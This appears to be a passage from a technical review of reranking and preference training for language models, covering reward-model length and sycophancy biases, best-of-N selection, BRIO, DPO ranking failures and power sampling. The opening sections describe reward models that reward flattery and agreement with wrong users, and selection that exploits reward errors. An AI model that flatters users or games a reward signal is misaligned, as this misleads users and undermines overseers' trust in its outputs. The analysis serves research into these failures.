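Some reward-model errors are systematic. Suppose a score equals true quality plus half the answer's length, with quality and length independent and both in standard units. The highest-scoring of 100 answers would be 2.2 standard deviations above average in quality, but also 1.1 above average in length, even though the extra length has no value. A small bias that hardly affects a single comparison becomes easy to see when the answer is chosen from many.

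A length bias is hard to remove because longer answers are sometimes better. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), part of the link between length and reward reflects real information, and the relation flattens beyond roughly 100 tokens. A fixed penalty on length would therefore penalize useful detail too.

Style can mislead a reward model in the same way. In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, a detailed step-by-step solution to a word problem about laundry used the wrong person's amount in the third step. It also did not follow the required answer format, yet the reward model ranked it first of 1,000 candidates. Their penalty moved it to 996th.

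Flattery, or sycophancy, includes agreeing with users when they are wrong. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tests for it by adding a suggested answer to the user's message and checking whether the reward model still scores the correct answer higher. The test uses only questions that the reward model ranked correctly without the suggestion, so ignorance of the answer cannot explain a change. The paper reports that this bias is hard to correct with simple linear methods because it lies along the same direction as the reward in the model's internal states.

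Written principles don't reliably stop reward models from favoring sycophancy either. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), the language model Gemma compared answers using the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models, which discourages sycophancy. A reward model fitted to those comparisons still gave sycophancy a positive weight. This reward model has a separate weight for each named behavior, so its developers could see the problem and require the weight to be zero or negative. Most reward models produce only a single score, without this breakdown.

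Correcting one bias can also strengthen another. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites work by Beigi and colleagues, who found that length and flattery occupy nearly the same region of a reward model's internal states. When they trained a generator to exploit one, the other also increased. A developer who corrects for length should check whether the selected answers have become more flattering.

### Does a high benchmark score predict better selection?

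Benchmarks for reward models usually measure how often a model scores the preferred or correct answer highest among a few options. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found a correlation of 0.87 between reward models' scores on its benchmark and their results when used for best-of-N. The benchmark's factuality questions were the most informative. The correlation was weaker for IFEval, which tests whether answers follow exact instructions, and for PopQA, a set of factual questions. The downstream tasks also included mathematics and programming, so the result is better evidence for tasks with checkable answers than for open-ended chat.

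*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) found a much weaker relation between reward models' order on a benchmark and their order in best-of-N when the goal was to match individual users' preferences. The rank correlation, where 1 means identical orders and 0 means no relation, was 0.09 for each of two existing datasets adapted for personal preferences and 0.26 for the paper's own benchmark. All the reported correlations are multiples of 1/35, as they would be if only six reward models were ranked, so these values are very uncertain.

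A benchmark can also miss the errors that matter most in a large pool. A reward model that overrates one answer in 1,000 would score almost perfectly on a test of ordinary answer pairs, but it would usually return an overrated answer from a pool of 1,000. Developers therefore need to test a reward model on the answers it selects from pools of the size they plan to use.

### Why a moderate number of candidates often works

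The case against best-of-N comes mostly from very large pools, but much smaller pools already provide much of the benefit. In the example with normal errors, going from one candidate to 16 raises quality by 1.25. Going from 16 to 100 takes about six times as much compute and raises it by another 0.52.

Gao and colleagues' curve supports the same choice. If quality peaks at about 150 candidates, 16 candidates provide 90% of the maximum gain. If it peaks at four, 16 candidates still provide about half of the maximum gain. A moderate number of candidates is therefore fairly safe when the location of the peak is unknown, provided that the reward model is at least somewhat accurate on the prompts in question.

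It is not safe when the reward model is wrong from the start, as some of Khalaf and colleagues' small models were. The best N can also vary from prompt to prompt, and may be impossible to know in advance, as Huang and colleagues point out. Khalaf and colleagues' method for finding it needs a sample of answers that have both reward-model scores and trustworthy quality scores. A stronger but slower judge could provide the quality scores. Human ratings of answers selected from, say, 1, 4, 16 and 64 candidates would show more directly whether quality was still rising.

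## Summaries, and training the generator to rank its own outputs

Developers can train the generator itself to give better outputs higher probabilities, instead of reranking finished outputs. This can improve results even when the model generates only one output. In 2021 and 2022, researchers compared the two approaches on news summaries. Some later training methods for chatbots and reasoning models have a similar aim.

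### Better summaries further down the list

Much of this research used CNN/DailyMail, a collection of news articles published with short highlights. Researchers treat the highlights as reference summaries and use ROUGE to compare a system's summary with them. ROUGE-1 is twice the number of words the two summaries share, divided by the total number of words in both and multiplied by 100. Suppose the reference is "The council has cancelled its spring clean-up" and the system writes "The council cancelled the clean-up". They share four words and have twelve in total, so ROUGE-1 is 67. ROUGE-2 does the same for pairs of neighboring words and gives 20. ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that both summaries contain in the same order, with gaps allowed.

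Ravaut, Joty and Chen (2022), in *SummaReranker*, measured how much the summarization model PEGASUS could gain from a better choice among its own candidate summaries. They generated the candidates with beam search, top-k and top-p sampling, and diverse beam search, which penalizes candidates for resembling one another. The table shows ROUGE-1 scores.

| Candidates per article | Model's first choice | SummaReranker's choice | Oracle | Share of the gap closed |
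|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 from beam search | 44.2 | 46.1 | 51.1 | 28% |
| 15 from diverse beam search | 44.6 | 46.8 | 54.3 | 23% |
| 60 from all four methods | 44.2 | 47.0 | 57.7 | 21% |

These shares are measured from the model's first choice, because the paper gives no ROUGE score for a randomly chosen candidate. The two scores may be close, since PEGASUS's ranking of its diverse beam candidates was not significantly better than a random order. As in translation, the oracle selects candidates by comparing them with the reference, so it partly favors one writer's wording. A reader would probably gain less from perfect selection than the table suggests.

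SummaReranker takes an article and one candidate summary and estimates the probability that the summary is the best of the candidates. To train it, Ravaut and colleagues needed candidates like those it would rank in use, but a generator writes unusually good summaries of articles it was trained on. So they trained two generators, each on half of the articles, and used each to summarize the half it had not been trained on.

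In one example, an article reported that a council had stopped collecting roadside litter because of safety rules. The model's first choice opened with the criticism of council chiefs. SummaReranker picked a summary that omitted this criticism and included campaigner Sir Andrew Motion's accusation that officials were ruining the countryside. Three people compared the two systems' summaries of 50 articles from each of three datasets, and on average they more often judged SummaReranker's choice to be the more faithful.

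An earlier reranker, *SimCLS* (Liu and Liu, 2021), converts the article and each summary into separate lists of numbers and scores each summary by how similar its list is to the article's. It raised the ROUGE-1 score of BART, another summarization model, from 44.16 to 46.67. Jiang, Lin and Ren (2022) argued in *PairReranker* that candidates from one model are too alike to judge separately. Their reranker reads the article with two summaries at once, keeps the better one and compares it with the next. It scored 47.29 with PEGASUS, compared with 47.16 for SummaReranker's best result.

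PairReranker also worked on summaries by GPT-3, although it had never trained on any. It raised ROUGE-1 from 38.0 to 40.4, closing 33% of the gap to an oracle's score of 45.5. GPT-3 scored below PEGASUS even with the reranker, probably because PEGASUS had trained on thousands of these highlights and GPT-3 had not learned their style.

### BRIO: teaching the generator the order

In *BRIO*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2022) first tested how well BART ranked its own summaries. For each article they took BART's best and worst candidate summaries, which averaged 54.0 and 33.5 ROUGE-1. BART gave the better one the higher probability only 54.8% of the time. Its training had raised the probability of the reference summary without ever comparing two imperfect summaries.

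BRIO adds this comparison. It generates a set of candidates for each training article, ranks them by ROUGE, and scores each one by its log-probability divided by a power of its length. If f is this score, the ranking loss is the sum, over every pair of candidates, of

max(0, f(worse) − f(better) + λ × difference in rank)

The constant λ sets how far apart the scores should be. Suppose λ is 0.1, the best candidate scores −0.50 and the third-best scores −0.45. They are two ranks apart, so the penalty is −0.45 + 0.50 + 0.20 = 0.25. It falls to zero once the best candidate leads by at least 0.20.

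The full training loss is

loss = ordinary loss on the reference summary + γ × ranking loss

A model trained with the ranking loss alone can score summaries but can no longer write them well. It serves as a separate reranker that can be compared directly with a retrained generator, since both start from the same network and learn from the same kind of ranking. XSum contains BBC articles with one-sentence summaries, and the results are again ROUGE-1 scores.

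| System | CNN/DailyMail | XSum | New York Times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original generator | 44.3 | 47.5 | 55.8 |
| BRIO as a separate reranker | 47.3 | 48.1 | 56.0 |
| BRIO as the generator | 47.8 | 49.1 | 57.8 |

The retrained generator did better than the reranker on all three datasets, and it needs only an ordinary beam search, with no second scoring pass. On the New York Times articles, the generator gained two points and the reranker gained almost nothing. Retraining lets the generator write new summaries, so it isn't limited to the old model's candidates as a reranker is.

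Training also fixed the problem with wide beams. As the beam width rose from 4 to 100, BART's score fell from 44.3 to 42.8, but BRIO's rose from 47.8 to 48.2. BART had learned to copy a flaw in the data and ended 96 of its 11,490 test summaries with an invitation to "click here". BRIO never wrote this phrase, probably because candidates that contained it rarely had high ROUGE scores.

After training, the model ranked the better summary first in 79.6% of the best-against-worst pairs, but among 16 of its own candidates for the same article, the rank correlation between probability and ROUGE was still only 0.18, up from 0.05 for BART. BRIO was also trained on ROUGE, the metric later used to evaluate it. Liu and colleagues partly addressed this by ranking the training candidates with BERTScore, which compares texts by meaning, and ROUGE-1 still rose to 47.5. But both metrics compare a summary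 with the same reference, so human ratings would have been stronger evidence.

### Why DPO leaves many answers in the wrong order

Chat answers have no reference text to rank them by, so training relies on people's choices between pairs of answers. Like BRIO, sequence-likelihood calibration (SLiC) methods train the generator to give better outputs higher likelihood. The SLiC version for human feedback directly widens the difference between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers.

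Direct preference optimization (DPO) works with a change in probability instead. It compares the model in training with a fixed copy from before this training, the reference model, and treats the log-ratio of the two probabilities as a reward:

reward(x, y) = β × [log p_new(y | x) − log p_ref(y | x)]

The constant β sets how strongly the method keeps the new model close to the old one. DPO then applies the usual reward-model loss, which falls as the preferred answer's reward rises above the other answer's.

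DPO's reward measures the change in an answer's log-probability from the reference model, so DPO can succeed on a pair without making the preferred answer more probable than the rejected one. Suppose the reference model gives the preferred answer a log-probability of −50 and the rejected one −40, and training moves them to −46 and −44. With β = 0.1, the rewards are 0.4 and −0.4, so their order is right, and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.37. But the rejected answer is still more probable. The preferred answer becomes more probable only when the loss drops below 0.31. If the two log-probabilities had started 50 apart, the loss would have to drop below 0.007.

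Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, measured how often this happens. They tested four chat models with about seven billion parameters, including Llama 2 Chat and two models trained with DPO. On one set of human preferences, the preferred answer had the higher log-probability only 40% to 42% of the time. Dividing the log-probability by length raised this to 53% to 54%. The first figure is low partly because preferred answers are usually longer, but even the second is close to chance.

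Chen and colleagues trained three models with DPO and tracked how their rankings of individual pairs changed. When the loss on new data was lowest, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model had ranked wrongly. Most of the fall in the loss came from widening the margin in pairs that were already ranked correctly.

Perfect training would do much better, though it would still not always put the preferred answer first. If a fraction a of raters prefer one answer, perfect training would multiply the ratio of that answer's probability to the other's by [a / (1 − a)]^(1/β). With 60% agreement and β = 0.1, the factor is about 58, so a preferred answer that started out 100 times less probable than the other would remain less probable. But Chen and colleagues calculated that perfect training would typically rank over 90% of pairs correctly by log-probability score, so most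 of the shortfall comes from training that stops far from this ideal.

These results show that preference training can succeed without making likelihood a good reranker. They are only indirect evidence of how well a chat model ranks its own candidates, because many of the pairs contain answers written by other models or people. The DPO reward, which subtracts the reference model's log-probability from the trained model's, may be a better score for reranking because training adjusts it.

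Training a model further on ranking can also make it write worse. Early in training, ranking accuracy and the share of the model's answers that a GPT-4 judge preferred rose together. Once the model had moved far from the reference model, ranking accuracy kept rising but this win rate fell. Chen and colleagues suspect that widening the margins too far damages the writing ability learned in pretraining.

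A language model can also rank answers by replying to questions about them. Its replies may disagree with the probabilities it assigns to the answers, as Qwen2.5-Coder's did in Ribeiro and Devanbu's test. Training can bring a model's judging and writing closer together. For example, Jiao and colleagues' models became better at writing programs by learning to rank them.

### Moving coverage into the first answer

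Reinforcement learning on checked answers uses correctness itself as the reward, so r(y) is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If training also penalizes distance from the original model with a weight of β, the ideal result is

p_new(y) ∝ p_base(y) × e^(r(y)/β)

where the sign ∝ means that the results are rescaled to sum to one. Every correct answer's probability grows by the same factor relative to every wrong one. With β = 0.25, this factor is about 55. A problem that the model solved in 10% of attempts would then have a success rate of 86%, while one it solved in 0.1% of attempts would reach only 5%. Pass@1 moves toward coverage, but mainly on problems that the model could already solve fairly often.

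In this ideal case, coverage cannot fall, because no correct answer loses probability. In real training, the model learns only from the answers it samples. If every sampled answer to a hard problem is wrong, training does not reinforce the rare correct ones, and updates for other problems can make them even rarer. A drop in the success rate from 1% to 0.1% would hardly affect pass@1, but it would cut the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts from 92% to 23%.

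In 2025, researchers disagreed about what this kind of training adds. Yue and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning and found that the original models caught up when given enough attempts per problem. They concluded that training mostly makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce. *ProRL* argued that longer training does expand what a model can solve, and another group argued that models learn new skills by combining old ones.

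Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, examined the question on 120 problems from the AIME competition. They trained two Qwen3 base models without instruction tuning them first. The table shows the percentage of problems each model solved at least once.

| Attempts per problem | 4B, base | 4B, after training | 8B, base | 8B, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3 | 19.8 | 19.8 | 28.3 |
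| 16 | 31.0 | 39.4 | 38.6 | 50.1 |
| 64 | 43.3 | 51.9 | 50.2 | 57.4 |
| 256 | 61.6 | 61.4 | 68.3 | 66.8 |

The trained models led by a wide margin at any number of attempts a user would normally pay for, but the lead was gone at 256. This supports Yue and colleagues' finding, although lucky guesses in the last row may hide a difference in the ability to solve the hardest problems. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one 23% of the time.

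Zhang and colleagues then looked for the tokens responsible for the gain. They had the 4B base model write each solution, but wherever its most probable next token differed from the trained model's, they inserted the trained model's choice. These replacements, at about 4% of positions, recovered 90.5% of the improvement in pass@1. Making the base model begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, recovered 35% on its own.

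The trained model seems to have learned more than a few useful habits like writing "Wait" before checking a step. When Zhang and colleagues inserted "Wait" by a fixed rule, accuracy fell from 10.0% to 4.5%. In a sample of successful solutions, three quarters of the replaced tokens were ordinary changes of wording. The base model could evidently continue a good solution once it had the right token, but it often ranked another token first.

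With 256 attempts, the two models combined solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model alone. The combination's lead over the base model was about the same size but could be due to chance. The trained model's choices were therefore useful on problems it did not solve by itself. Reordering a few tokens can lead to solutions that neither model found in as many attempts, so "only reorders existing abilities" is too simple a description of training. However, the experiment doesn't show that training created new reasoning, and results from two small models trained on one set of mathematics problems don't establish what much longer training does.

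### Getting similar gains from likelihood alone

Karan and Du's *Reasoning with Sampling* gives the strongest evidence that a base model's own probabilities already rank its outputs well. It samples from the power distribution, which raises the probability of each whole output to a power α and so can favor a different first token than a low temperature would. Suppose that first token A leads to one complete output, with probability 0.40, and first token B leads to two, with probability 0.30 each. At a temperature of 1/4, the sampler picks B 84% of the time, because B's total probability of 0.60 is higher. Sampling from the power distribution with α = 4 picks A 61% of the time, because A leads to the most probable complete output.

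No program can compute the power distribution directly, since that would require a sum over all possible outputs. Karan and Du approximate it with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which needs only the ratio between two probabilities:

1. The model writes a block of 192 tokens.
2. The program picks a random position in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything after it.
3. The program always accepts the new version if it compares well under the power distribution, and otherwise accepts it with a probability equal to the ratio between the two versions. A correction accounts for how likely the model was to propose each one.
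4. After ten such attempts, the model writes the next block.

On typical MATH500 solutions, this takes almost nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved with one final answer.

| Model and benchmark | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
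| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GPQA | 27.8 | 35.3 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |

Power sampling came close to reinforcement learning on mathematics and did better on programming. The reinforcement learning used only mathematics problems and made Phi's programs worse, which makes the programming result less impressive. Low temperature accounts for much of power sampling's gain. With Qwen2.5-Math on MATH500, it supplied 19.4 points of the 25.2-point gain, presumably by preventing the unlikely tokens that ordinary sampling sometimes draws.

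The power distribution is the ideal result of reinforcement learning in which the reward is the base model's own log-probability, multiplied by a suitable constant. With that reward, the earlier formula produces p_base raised to a power. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) develops this connection and cites an interpretation of such gains as computational, meaning that good answers become easier to find. The process adds no outside information about which answers are correct.

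### Why the same likelihood fails elsewhere

High likelihood helps this much on MATH500 even though the most probable translation is often empty and likelihood barely separates working programs from broken ones. Part of the explanation is that practical samplers never get very close to the power distribution. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, found that these samplers behave like a limited search for likely text. In one run of a faster sampler, 64 partial solutions ended up with only six distinct beginnings.

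A simple likelihood reranker nearly matched the faster power sampler. On MATH500, Qwen2.5-7B solved 63.1% of the problems at a low temperature and 70.6% with the faster power sampler. Generating 16 answers in parallel and repeatedly keeping the four most probable unfinished ones solved 70.0%. Choosing among finished answers by mean log-probability solved 67.2%, while choosing by the sum solved 62.6%, slightly below the 63.1% solved without reranking.

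Talwar and colleagues then trained models to match the power distribution more closely. With the Qwen2.5-7B base model, this failed because the outputs became far too short, the same length bias that makes empty translations so probable. A limited search avoids both problems because it never reaches the overly short outputs. Closer matching did help the instruction-tuned version of the same model, which scored 78.4%, compared with 75.4% at a low temperature. Talwar and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning had given that model a strong tendency to produce answers of suitable length.

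How well likelihood tracks correctness also depends on the benchmark. Zenn and Geiping found a positive average relation between the two within prompts only on MATH500. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues found that power sampling improved all three of their base models on MATH500 but gave no consistent gain on AIME. On AIME, it raised the share of Qwen3-4B's answers that ended in repetition from 6.7% to 13.1%. Repetitive text is highly predictable, as candidate C was in the opening example.

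Even on MATH500, Zhang and colleagues found that power sampling recovered only 18% to 27% of the gain from reinforcement learning, compared with 87% calculated from Karan and Du's figures for Qwen2.5-Math. Part of the difference is that Zhang and colleagues measured gains relative to sampling at a temperature of 0.6, which already avoids many unlikely tokens. Karan and Du's 87% falls to 61% if we measure from a low-temperature baseline instead. Differences in the models and their training may explain the rest.

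Sharpening can also make a later vote pick the wrong answer, because it favors the most probable single derivation. In the earlier example, five correct derivations with a probability of 0.08 each total 0.40, against 0.15 for a single wrong one. Raising each derivation's probability to the fourth power makes the wrong answer about two and a half times as probable as the correct one.

Yang, Sun and Ma (2026) observed this effect in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*. With α = 4, power sampling lowered voting accuracy in seven of nine combinations of model and benchmark, by up to 18.5 percentage points. In a typical case, the correct answer gained probability but the strongest wrong answer gained more. The same α also affected some problems far more than others, because the range of log-probabilities differs between problems. As a remedy, they weight each solution by its rank within the problem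 and limit the extra weight given to the top-ranked solutions.

### What a reranker adds after training

A reranker adds little if training has already taught the generator the same score. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues found that sampling from the power distribution with 16 candidates improved their untrained model by 12.4 points. After they trained the model to imitate that distribution, it scored 11.6 points above the untrained model with a single answer, and running the sampler on the trained model added only 1.6 more.

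Reinforcement learning on checked answers leaves more room for improvement. The next table shows results from a separate run by Zhang and colleagues, in which the 4B model generated 16 answers to each AIME problem. The results are averaged over the four competition years.

| Model | One answer | Vote over 16 | Oracle over 16 | Share of the gap closed by voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 10.0% | 16.7% | 30.0% | 33% |
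| After reinforcement learning | 19.3% | 25.8% | 40.0% | 31% |

Training raised all three accuracies by about the same amount, so the gap between one answer and the oracle stayed at about 20 points. Voting, which needs no training, closed nearly a third of that gap both before and after training. The gap is smaller on easier problems. The trained model solved 84.4% of MATH-500 with one answer and would have solved 94.7% if an oracle had picked from 16 answers.

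Training can also make the candidates more alike. Among 16 AIME solutions, the base model produced an average of 15.6 different openings and the trained model produced 3.2. The number of different final answers fell much less, from 9.4 to 8.0. A developer who plans to rerank should therefore compare models by coverage as well as pass@1, and may prefer to stop training early, as Cobbe and colleagues did, if that gives a better pool of candidates.

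Training happens before the user's request arrives, so it can't use evidence that appears only afterward. That evidence may be an example input the user supplies for a program, a repository's own tests, or a difference between two patches that a judge can see only by reading them together. In Sunkaraneni and colleagues' experiment, comparing patches this way helped even though the judge was the same model that wrote them.
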